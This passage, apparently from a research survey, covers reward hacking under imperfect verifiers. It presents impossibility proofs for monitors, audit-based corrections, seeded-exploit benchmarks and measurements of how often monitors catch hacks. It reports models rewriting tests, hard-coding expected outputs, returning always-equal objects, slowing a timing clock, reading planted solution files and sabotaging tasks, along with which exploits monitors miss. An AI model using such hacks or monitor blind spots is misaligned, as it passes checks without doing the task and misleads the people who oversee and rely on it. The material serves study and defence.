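The share of correct responses rises at first because accepted responses as a whole are displacing rejected ones. It starts to fall once the shift toward hacks outweighs that gain, which happens when $p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$, where a dot means a rate of change. If training continued, hacks would eventually replace all the correct responses. Starting from 30% correct and 20% hacked gives the same numbers with the two columns exchanged, and the hacks die out.

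The threshold of one half applies only to this example. Moya, Thornley and Lin also simulated a one-step choice problem, known as a contextual bandit, with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each. They knew which responses were correct and could compute every gradient exactly. The pass rate began at two thirds. When hacks initially made up 10% of accepted responses, correctness and the pass rate rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and later fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. Leakage was initially −1 and hack bias was $4q$, so the hacked share grew whenever it started above a quarter.

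The rejected responses also mattered. When the researchers changed only those responses' features, so that leakage began at −3, correctness no longer fell in the run that started with 30% hacks. A small neural network that learned its own features reproduced the pattern for all three starting shares of hacks.

### One record, two truths

A developer watching the run in the table would see the pass rate climb from 50% to 99%. The three impossibility results apply even to a monitor that sees far more and lacks only information about $c$. This monitor has all prompts, responses and verdicts, the model's parameters at every moment, and anything computable from them.

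All three proofs swap the headings "correct" and "hacked" in the table. They replace the true labelling $c_1$ with $c_2 = R - c_1$, which reverses the label of every accepted response and leaves the rejected ones alone. They then compare a training run where $c_1$ is true with one where $c_2$ is true, using the same starting model and the same random draws. If the two records agree up to some step, both runs pick the same next prompt, produce the same response, receive the same verdict and make the same update, so the records also agree after the next step and, by induction, at every step. The argument works for any two labellings that fit the verifier, because nothing in training depends on which one is true.

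First, the verifier's record can't show whether hacks exist. The same record is consistent with every accepted response being correct and with some of them being hacks. A monitor that uses only the record therefore raises an alarm equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

The record also cannot show which accepted responses are wrong, even if the monitor is told that hacks exist. The labellings $c_1$ and $c_2$ both contain hacks, and they disagree about every accepted response. Any verdict on an accepted response is therefore right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so under at least one of them the monitor errs with a probability of at least 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

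The third result is that no correction based on the record alone, even one that doesn't identify the hacks, is guaranteed to make hacks rarer without making correct responses rarer. Such a correction would have to work under both labellings. But the responses that are hacks under $c_1$ are the correct ones under $c_2$, so the correction would have to both lower their probability and not lower it.

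This applies to the usual safeguard of penalizing a model for drifting far from its starting point. The penalty limits how far hacks can spread, but it can't guarantee that they become rarer. Moya, Thornley and Lin tested a different penalty, on the steepness of the reward, in the bandit simulations. In less than a quarter of cases, its strongest setting reduced hacks without also reducing correct responses, and it never did so when the labels were exchanged.

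Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had earlier shown how one set of observations can fit two different true rewards, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot's data could not settle whether the shower reward was false and the reward for baking cakes genuine, or the reverse. They proved that if any true reward and any corruption of it are possible, every strategy's worst-case loss is at least half of the largest loss possible. They suggested richer data as one way to overcome this problem.

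### Correcting training with audits

An audit gives the true label of an accepted response, which rules out every labelling that disagrees with it. The simplest way to use audits in training is to add a term to each update that lowers the probability of the hacks they found. Because the same parameters determine the probabilities of hacks and correct responses, this term can make correct responses less likely too.

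The remedy in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, projected audit correction, removes from the push any part that would change the pass rate. The pass rate then grows at that moment exactly as it would have without the correction, so any probability the correction takes from hacks must go to correct responses. Hacks become rarer only if the correction outweighs the pressure from the verifier's reward. If it keeps a minimum strength throughout, and the audits cover every hack the model produces, then the hacked share at time $t$ is at most a weighted average of two numbers:

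$$q(t) \le w\,q(0) + (1-w)\,\frac{D}{4k}, \qquad w = e^{-kt}.$$

Here $k$ is the size of the correction multiplied by a measure of how effectively it acts on hacks, and $D$ is an upper limit on the pressure toward hacks. The weight $w$ shrinks from 1 toward 0, so the initial hacked share fades, but some hacking can persist as long as the verifier rewards it.

Auditing every response would defeat the purpose of an automatic verifier, but a developer can audit each accepted response with probability $\rho$ and count each hack found $1/\rho$ times. This correction is right on average, though noisy in any single batch. It doesn't account for hacks in responses that have no chance of an audit.

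Moya, Thornley and Lin tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last pair of the twelve-digit answer. Every prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct last pair, so copying the hint was a hack. The researchers first trained the model on examples of correct, hacked and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning. The table shows results on test prompts, averaged over five runs.

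| | Correct | Hacked | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| After training without audits | 2.2% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Projected correction, every accepted response audited | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.9% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% | 99.5% |
| Simple correction, every accepted response audited | 98.4% | 1.2% | 99.7% |
| Simple correction, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% | 99.5% |

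The pass rate ended at about 99% in every case, whether the model was nearly always right or nearly always wrong. About 72 audits per run worked almost as well as 293. The projection worked faster but gave no advantage by the end. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it. However, the task suited the method, because the audits were always right and the demonstrations had taught one simple hack.

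The projected correction did much worse in an outside test. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, used Countdown-Code, where a model has to reach a target number with an arithmetic expression and can cheat by changing the target. Hacks started at about a quarter of responses. By the last ten of 40 steps, they made up 64.8% with the projected correction and 15.2% with the simple one. Li and colleagues note that the projected method still rewards hacks at every step, while the projection stops the correction from directly opposing that reward. The test doesn't cleanly refute the method, because the original rule wrecked the model within one step, and adapting it voided its guarantee. They also ran each version only once.

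They had more success changing the reward. Both teams used GRPO, a training algorithm that produces a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If caught hacks score the same as failures, every response in a group whose only passes were caught hacks gets the same score, and the model learns nothing from that group. Li and colleagues therefore gave caught hacks −0.8, failures 0.2 and passes 1.2, so that a caught hack scored as far below a failure as a pass scored above it.

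They also audited the groups with the fewest passes first, because a hack gains most when few other responses in its group pass. In Countdown-Code this reduced hacking to 0.08%, while auditing the same fraction of passes in random groups, with the same penalty, left it at 50.1%. On a set of programming problems, with three runs of each method, hacking fell to near zero with targeted audits and ended between 36% and 52% with random ones. Whether an audit budget is enough can therefore depend on which groups are audited.

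### How far the result reaches

The impossibility results concern guarantees that hold for every labelling the verifier allows, including absurd ones. One such labelling counts a copied repair as honest work and an original, working repair as a hack. People would reject it because they understand what it means to repair software, but the verifier's record doesn't contain that understanding. A monitor that reads transcripts may have no more text than the training record holds. It can avoid the impossibility results only if it gets such an understanding from another source, as Poolside's AI judges did from their written criteria for each hack.

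Assumptions about how a verifier errs also have to come from outside its record, and they can completely change the predicted outcome of training. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model errors as random flips. If the verifier accepts 90% of attempts at a correct answer and 30% of attempts at a wrong one, correct answers receive more reward on average and training favors them. They prove that in their model wrong answers die out whenever the verifier does better than chance, and noise only slows learning. Experiments with artificial noise on programming tasks showed the same boundary. But a hack that works because a test is missing passes every time, so it receives as much reward as a correct answer.

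Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, also treat errors as random and use the verifier's error rates to correct the training updates. This correction requires knowing or estimating those rates, which a single verifier's record doesn't contain.

Fixed, repeatable verifier errors don't always lead to more wrongly rewarded solutions as training continues, either. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small Qwen coding model on short Python tasks with about three tests each. Some solutions passed these tests but failed a stricter suite of about a hundred. These made up 14.5% of rewarded solutions in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The model also ended within 0.2 points of one trained on the stricter suite. Runs twice as long with two other models showed no growth in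 this share, although for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise.

The growth condition suggests a possible reason. The wrong programs looked like genuine attempts and took many different forms, so learning to produce them may have been much like learning to produce correct ones, which would make the hack bias small. In the digit task, by contrast, the model could produce every hack the same way, by copying the hint. Zhang's experiment suggests that the theory's conditions for hacking to grow may not hold for ordinary gaps in a test suite.

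The same experiment shows that outside knowledge can be unreliable. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded solutions that had failed the stricter suite. Under the first written rules, 68.8% of them counted as wrong. A human adjudicator then reviewed the evidence and revised the rules, which lowered the figure to 47.6%. Many of the others had failed because the stricter tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs or hit a time limit. A developer who trusted the stricter suite would have mislabelled about half of these solutions.

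Zhang asked two large AI models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, to read code and tell wrong solutions the verifier had accepted from correct ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, they scored 0.89 and 0.79 on the small model's errors, but 0.62 and 0.64 on their own. Favoritism toward their own code is unlikely to explain the lower scores, because each did about as badly on the other's errors. Errors by stronger models may be harder to recognize, although two judges on one set of tasks can't establish that.

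Mistakes like these matter more when audits feed back into training. Li and colleagues assume that their audits are reliable, and warn that training would otherwise push the model toward whatever the audits miss. If a fallible audit determines the reward, it is part of the verifier, so the argument from two truths applies to everything it accepts.

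## Test tasks in which cheating can be recognised with certainty

Audits are fallible because the auditor has to work out afterwards whether an output did the task. A tester can avoid this problem by planting a loophole in the task. The impossibility proofs don't rule this out, because the tester knows where the loophole is and what using it looks like. A *seeded exploit* is a known exploit, or an opportunity for one, that a tester plants to see whether a model uses it or a verifier catches it.

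The quickest way to use such a task is to submit the exploit directly to the verifier, without involving a model. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested AI judges that compare an answer with a reference solution by submitting strings that answered nothing. On 471 problems, a judge based on Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" 1.5% of the time and "True" 0.4% of the time, and it rejected every other string. Its recall for "Thought process:" is therefore 98.5%. This kind of check can't show which exploits a model would come up with, so the four designs below give a model a chance to cheat and record what it does.

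### Tests that contradict the instruction

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 make two altered versions of each test file from ordinary programming tasks. The one-off version changes a single expected result, so that a test which required f(2) to equal 4 now requires 5. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a contradictory copy, so f(2) has to equal both 4 and 5. The instruction still describes the original task, forbids changing the tests, and tells the agent to stop and report any test that is wrong. A program that follows the instruction should fail, so every pass counts as a hack.

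The benchmark contains both versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained algorithm problems. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the spoiled tests on the developers' repair and on the unrepaired program. They discarded any task where either program passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They had no standard solutions for checking the LiveCodeBench tasks.

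OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. The agents could read and edit the tests, and more than 79% of the hacks by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did so by rewriting them. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Some of their programs checked for the tested input and returned the expected value, while others counted how often they were called and returned a different answer the second time. In one Django task, GPT-5 returned an object programmed to count as equal to any text.

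The labels are slightly less certain than the design suggests. OpenAI's audit found that many SWE-bench Verified tests check details that the description never mentions. If the altered value is one of those details, an agent can follow the altered test without breaking the instruction. The conflicting version should rule this out, but it doesn't in one of the paper's examples, from the astronomy library Astropy. The instruction is to raise an error about a missing attribute instead of the property that used it, while the altered tests require an error that matches both names. The testing tool only checks that each name appears somewhere in the message, so a program could pass by mentioning both, as an honest programmer might do.

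Honest programs probably rarely pass by luck. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, passes fell almost to zero, and most of the few programs that still passed seemed to allow for unexpected tests.

A bigger limitation is that the design can't detect copying. The published repair fails the spoiled tests, so a model that constantly looked up and copied published repairs could still score 0% on ImpossibleBench, the best possible result. Jain found this kind of copying in most of the SWE-Bench Pro runs he examined.

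### Loopholes that trigger an alarm

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in tasks that can also be solved honestly. Their Hack-Verifiable TextArena consists of 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and haggling over a used car, and gives the agent a simulated file system. In the one-player games, this contains a file with the solution, source code with a bug, or both. The Wordle bug, for example, fills out a guess that is too short with letters from the secret word. In the two-player games, one file reveals the opponent's private instructions, and the game adds the contents of another to what the opponent reads each turn.

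A fixed rule raises a flag when the agent reads the solution or the opponent's instructions, exploits the bug, or writes to the opponent's file. Roth and colleagues had 12 models each play five series of three games in every environment. They counted a series as hacked if it raised at least one flag. The hacking rate averaged 17.2% across models and loopholes, but varied widely by loophole.

| Model | Read the solution | Exploited a bug | Read the opponent's instructions | Wrote to the opponent's file |
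|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

A tester who had planted only files would have concluded that GPT-5.4 mini never cheats. Only five games have a bug, and each model played about 25 series of these games, so the samples are small, but a difference between 0% and 40% is too large to be noise.

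The rule shows with certainty that an agent opened a file, but it is less clear whether opening it was cheating, because the prompt offers the agent the file system and the benchmark's instructions don't forbid looking around. Roth and colleagues accept that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, or that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. They argue that most of the hacks were deliberate, because models that hacked once nearly always did it again and some described their plan as cheating in their written reasoning. Repetition is weak evidence, since an agent that saw nothing wrong with the trick would repeat it too. The written reasoning is more persuasive. In one Wordle game, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected the short-guess bug as against the rules, yet kept investigating where the game stored the secret word.

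The alarms cover only the planted loopholes. The method assumes that the original game had no bugs of its own. If it had any, an agent could exploit one to win without triggering an alarm.

### A weak verifier beside a secure one

The research group EleutherAI built djinn, a set of about 750 programming problems, around pairs of verifiers. The group's *Investigating reward hacking* describes 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own weak verifier. One of the easiest exploits is to insert a particular string as a comment. In a harder one, the verifier computes the expected output from the same input data it passes to the submitted program, so the program can replace that data with a case whose answer is already known. The problem descriptions contain hints presented as specifications, logs or error messages. According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, each problem's verifier accepts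 the true solution and the intended exploit but rejects other kinds of exploit.

A program that passes the weak verifier and fails the secure one counts as a hack. This comparison also flags honest programs with bugs that the weak verifier missed, and EleutherAI reports that these made up many of the apparent hacks in one training run. An exploit that passed both verifiers would count as honest work. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a similar separation into the puzzle that Li and colleagues later used to test audits.

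The variety of exploits let EleutherAI study whether a model that learns some kinds goes on to use others. The team trained models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds and then tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. A model that rarely cheats on planted tasks can therefore still have a considerable ability to cheat, and may use it when given a different prompt.

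Planting exploits doesn't guarantee that a model will learn them. In EleutherAI's earlier reinforcement learning runs on these problems, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the weak and secure verifiers' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward.

### The same puzzle with different names

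*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles that already contain a loophole, so the researchers did not have to plant one. The model reads a description of some trains, including which ones are heading east, and has to write a general rule that explains the difference. Suppose train0 is eastbound and pulls a red car, car0, while train1 is westbound and pulls a blue car, car1. The intended answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car.

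People can word the same rule in many ways, so the usual verifier applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether it picks out exactly the eastbound ones. An answer that just lists the eastbound trains also passes.

The stronger check renames the trains and cars and applies the same answer to the renamed puzzle, without asking the model for a new one. Train0 and its car become t1 and c1, and train1 and its car become t2 and c2. The colors and directions stay the same, so the puzzle is logically unchanged.

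| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Any train with a red car is eastbound | Pass: picks train0 only | Pass: picks t1 only |
| Train0 is eastbound | Pass: picks train0 only | Fail: picks nothing |
| Any train with car0 is eastbound | Pass: picks train0 only | Fail: picks nothing |

Helff and colleagues call an answer a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second. The third answer is a list written in the form of a rule, and GPT-5 produced a longer version of it for one of their puzzles.

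Renaming can't affect an answer that mentions no names. In a larger puzzle, a model could list the eastbound trains by description, such as "the one with a short red car" and "the one with two blue cars". That answer would pass both checks even though the model hadn't found the pattern. The instructions require a minimal rule, but neither check measures the answer's length.

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. The table covers the 250 hardest. Its last column is the sum of the first two, which is the score the usual verifier would have reported.

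| Model | General rule | Shortcut | Score with the usual verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | under 1% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The usual verifier would have put GPT-5 nano, which found a general rule in only 3% of these puzzles, ahead of GPT-5.

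The models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without verifiable rewards took no shortcuts. Their claim that models trained with such rewards consistently take shortcuts is too strong, because the open models OLMo-3 7B and 32B had that training and took none, and the researchers had to presume how OpenAI's models were trained. A comparison within the OLMo family is more informative. OLMo-3.1 32B had the same setup as OLMo-3 32B but longer reinforcement learning, and it took 13 shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles.

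They also tested the cause directly by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, changing only the check that supplied the reward. With the usual check, the rewards under both checks rose together until about step 250. The usual check's reward then kept rising while the stronger check's leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the stronger check, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that training with the usual check caused the shortcuts that depend on names and that training with the stronger one prevented them. It doesn't rule out that the second model learned to list trains by description, because the gap would have stayed near zero in that case too.

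### What raises and lowers the rates

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) examines whether reasoning training makes models cheat more in situations unlike their training. Reasoning training is reinforcement learning, largely on mathematics and programming problems, that teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before answering. The paper introduces eight settings, only some of which involve code. In one, an agent has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty, and inventing a summary without reporting the problem counts as a hack. In another, a customer service agent has to send every customer a link for rating its work, and leaving out the link more often with angry customers counts as a hack. This second hack can be detected only by comparing two sets of conversations, so no single transcript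 can be labelled with certainty.

They compared four pairs of open models before and after reasoning training. The rate of cheating rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its earlier level. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the rise probably reflects greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress in the harder settings, such as the one with the empty file, to be able to cheat. Increasing a trained model's reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models cheated more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the error bars overlapped.

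Harder tasks led to more cheating in some designs and less in others. Helff and colleagues found 458 shortcuts in the harder half of their train puzzles and 40 in the easier half, and in Roth's games hacking generally rose with difficulty. In ImpossibleBench, models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. A likely reason is that the train puzzles and games always have an honest solution, and cheating becomes more attractive as that solution takes more work. ImpossibleBench tasks have no honest solution at any difficulty, and complicated projects are harder to rig.

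Instructions strongly affected how often some models cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when told to pass all the tests and 1% of the time when told to stop and report faulty ones. With the second prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, an option to hand the problem to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% but changed Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. In Roth's games, explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rates, but not to zero. The rates from these benchmarks therefore depend on the prompt and the available tools as well as the model.

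### Low rates and what can produce them

Most of these figures come from models that newer ones have replaced. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on December 1, covers current models and includes reward hacking as one of 17 benchmarks (Gray Swan, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's own announcement, which lists a slightly different set of OpenAI models, puts the best OpenAI and Anthropic models between 0.7% and 9.5%. With a spread this wide, frequent hacking can't be an unavoidable result of building a capable model.

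Gray Swan nevertheless argues, in a passage quoted by TechRadar, that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents get chances to cheat like these many times a day. At 0.8%, an agent that had 125 such chances a day would cheat about once a day. The estimate comes from only 25 scenarios. If the rate is a simple share of runs, 0.8% requires well over 100 runs, so most runs must have repeated a scenario.

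A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being evaluated. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues searched the models' visible text for remarks about being in an evaluation and found very few. They treat this count as a lower bound, since a model can suspect an evaluation without mentioning it and developers hide much of their models' reasoning. They also cite an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some planted scenarios after Anthropic altered its internal processing to make it less likely to voice such suspicions. ImpossibleBench seems especially prone to this problem, because real projects seldom contain two neighbouring tests that require opposite results.

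Cheating is harder to label with certainty in more natural tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used LiveCodeBench problems and made it easy for agents to hard-code the test cases or edit the test files. Agents could also pass honestly, so hacks had to be identified with extra tests that the agent never saw, an AI judge and a detector for edited test files. The results were then compared with human review. The AI judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the extra tests added little.

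Labels that are certain are most useful for measuring monitors, because a low cheating rate doesn't matter for that purpose as long as the tester collects enough hacks. Zhong and colleagues gave their labelled transcripts to two AI monitors, which caught 42% to 65% of the hacks on the SWE-bench tasks. These recall figures come from a set of hacks that were mostly rewritten tests and special-cased inputs and included no copied repairs.

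## Labelled transcripts and the share of exploits that monitors catch

Recall on ImpossibleBench's narrow set of hacks is a poor guide to recall on other exploits. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range by combining eleven public datasets of AI responses already labelled as hacks or honest work. The combined dataset has 92,761 rows and six categories of behavior: style gaming (such as padding an answer), sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), evaluation gaming (such as hard-coding expected results), environment exploitation (such as altering a time limit), reward tampering (rewriting the code that computes the reward) and deception.

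The main experiment used 5,021 items from six of the datasets. Each item is a task with one response, which may be a long record of an agent using tools. The experiment did not cover sycophancy, because it occurs only in multiple-choice questions. Six AI models served as monitors without extra training. Each read an item and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the response was to be a hack. An estimate of 50 or more counted as a flag.

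### AUROC and recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

When a monitor gives scores, its recall depends on the threshold for flagging a run. Suppose a monitor scores four exploits at 90, 80, 60 and 30, and five honest runs at 70, 40, 20, 10 and 5. With the threshold at 50, it catches three of the four exploits and flags one of the five honest runs, so recall is 75% at a false-alarm rate of 20%. A developer who can't accept any false alarms has to raise the threshold above 70, which lowers recall to 50%.

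AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a monitor's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen exploit scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run. The example contains 20 such pairs, and the exploit scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is closer to what a developer needs to know, because somebody has to review the flags. METR (2025) estimated that its staff could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation, and at that rate its best monitor caught 87% of reward hacks. Gabor and colleagues report that 18 of 789 runs in METR's evaluation of GPT-5 were hacks. At that frequency, most of the monitor's flags would be wrong. In 1,000 runs, it would catch about 20 of 23 hacks and also flag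 about 49 honest runs.

### Behind the score of 0.962

Qwen 3.5 Flash did best on RH-Detect, with an AUROC of 0.962 over all the items. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was just behind, and both classified more than 93% of the items correctly. But two of the six datasets, MALT from METR and TRACE from Patronus AI, were much harder than the rest. They consist of long records of agents using tools, which a monitor in real use would have to read. The last column of the table shows how much lower recall was on these two datasets than on the other four, at the threshold of 50.

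| Monitor | AUROC, all items | AUROC, other four datasets | AUROC, MALT and TRACE | Fall in recall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.978 | 0.878 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.978 | 0.902 | 28.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.958 | 0.847 | 25.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.913 | 0.791 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.805 | 0.871 | 15.3 |

The sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, became unavailable before the MALT tests.

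Recall can be calculated from the published accuracies and false-alarm rates. Qwen caught about 94% of the exploits in the four easier datasets and flagged 2% of the honest items. On MALT and TRACE, it caught about 70% of the exploits and flagged 10% of the honest items. Both kinds of error became more common, so Qwen wasn't just being more cautious about flagging. GPT-5 Nano flagged about 42% of honest items in the easier datasets and only 7% in the harder two, so its accuracy was higher on the harder two even though its recall was lower.

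Qwen's recall over all the items was about 90%. This is close to the higher figure because MALT and TRACE supply less than a fifth of the items, while two collections of short, prompted examples supply almost three quarters. If half the exploits had come from MALT and TRACE, recall would have been about 82% with the same monitor and threshold.

Qwen appears to have been less accurate on TRACE than on MALT. Its accuracy on the two datasets together was 80%, but it classified 91% of the 407 deception items correctly. Those items appear to come entirely from MALT, which contributes only 419 items, so Qwen's accuracy on the remaining items, nearly all from TRACE, must have been about 72%. Quan and colleagues scored a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, on each dataset separately, and its AUROC was 0.881 on MALT but 0.716 on TRACE. Much of the drop therefore probably comes from TRACE, and tool use alone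 can't explain it.

### Natural and staged exploits

METR drew MALT from 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. In 103 runs, a model hacked without being told to. METR found these runs through unusual scores, keyword searches and an AI classifier, then reviewed each one by hand. The dataset leaves out any hack that all three methods missed, so the 87% is recall on hacks METR had already found.

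METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, illustrates how much a single search method can miss. METR looked for hacks in the same set of runs by inspecting unusually high scores and by using an AI monitor. Both methods found the same two hacks, the monitor alone found two more, and score inspection alone found one more.

Monitors miss even some crude exploits. In one MALT run, an agent that had to speed up a program replaced the clock with one that ran a thousand times slower. A monitor based on o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and attributed the improvement to valid optimizations.

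Most of the misbehavior in MALT isn't reward hacking. METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or underperform in other ways, then had another model edit any mention of the instruction out of the reasoning. RH-Detect classifies sabotage as deception, and almost all of its MALT items are in that category. This part of the benchmark therefore mainly measures whether a monitor detects deliberate underperformance.

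The 517 transcripts in TRACE are synthetic. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them, including the users' messages, for *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). Of these, 268 contain hacks from 54 categories and 249 are honest. The instructions were to write subtle hacks that develop gradually, and honest transcripts that take some effort to recognise as honest. Three software engineers reviewed the results and rejected about a fifth.

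The best monitor tested, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it judged one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The paper calls this score the "detection rate" and describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but an F1 score combines that share, called recall, with precision, the share of flags that are correct. The macro version averages the F1 scores for hacks and honest runs. Tossing a coin would score about 50% on a set divided this evenly, so 45% is a very poor result. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when judging single transcripts, but it caught very few of the hacks.

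Monitors identified mechanical hacks, such as altered tests, much more reliably than hacks that depend on context, such as the misuse of a tool. They often treated a hack as acceptable because the user in the transcript had accepted the result or the agent had disclosed its shortcut. Deshpande and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more directed prompt and found that monitors still classified degenerate solutions as poor engineering rather than hacks.

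In RH-Detect, monitors did worst on environment exploitation. The four stronger monitors with results on all six datasets classified between 54% and 72% of its items correctly, compared with at least 98% for reward tampering. But the category has at most 43 items, including the honest ones. Qwen's 72% means 31 correct answers out of 43, which is compatible with a true accuracy from 57% to 83%. The items also seem to come only from MALT and TRACE, so the low scores may reflect how hard those datasets are in general rather than how hard environment exploits are to recognise.

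### Testing on a dataset the monitor has never seen

Quan and colleagues tested whether any benefit from training a monitor on labelled exploits carries over to a new dataset. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on five of the six datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but the change varied widely by dataset. One dataset improved by 0.239, while TRACE rose only from 0.716 to 0.742. School of Reward Hacks, a collection of short tasks with easily exploited scoring rules, fell from 0.869 to 0.729. When training included examples from all six datasets, the AUROC on held-out examples was 0.997.

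A developer who splits the available data at random gets a figure like 0.997. Each dataset has its own templates, formats and ways of producing labels, and a monitor can learn these without learning to recognise exploits. Testing the monitor on whole datasets left out of training gives a much better estimate of how it would do on a new source, although six datasets are a small sample of possible sources.

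### What the monitor can read

Agents often explain what they are doing, and a monitor may rely on those explanations. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured this reliance. They told three strong models to look for ways around the verifiers of command-line tasks, and collected 3,632 exploits. GPT-5.4 scored three versions of each exploit.

| What the monitor reads | AUROC | Recall at 5% false alarms |
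|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning and actions | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of hacking, and actions | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions and their results only | 0.92 | 44% |

The AUROC falls by only 0.05 while recall almost halves. AUROC averages recall over every false-alarm rate, including rates too high for any reviewer to handle, so it can hide a large drop at the strict thresholds that matter in practice.

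The 82% probably overstates the monitor's ability, since an agent that has been told to cheat is likely to discuss cheating. The 44% is uncertain because Bercovich and colleagues removed the commentary from the exploits but not from the honest runs they compared them with. Removing it from the honest runs too could change those runs' scores, and therefore the threshold for 5% false alarms.

Other experiments found smaller effects. METR saw little difference for reward hacking when it hid the reasoning, but few of its hacking runs had visible reasoning. In RH-Detect, removing the reasoning lowered the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950 on a set of 800 items and left GPT-5 Nano's unchanged. On a larger set, removing it raised the AUROC of the small Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849. Long reasoning may therefore distract a weak monitor more than it helps.

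The kind of exploit probably explains part of the disagreement. Overwriting a test is visible in the agent's actions, but a crude method that happens to pass can look like an honest attempt unless the agent explains why it chose that method. Such methods were among the exploits that became hardest to detect when Bercovich and colleagues rewrote the reasoning.

### Hidden tests, edited files and internal signals

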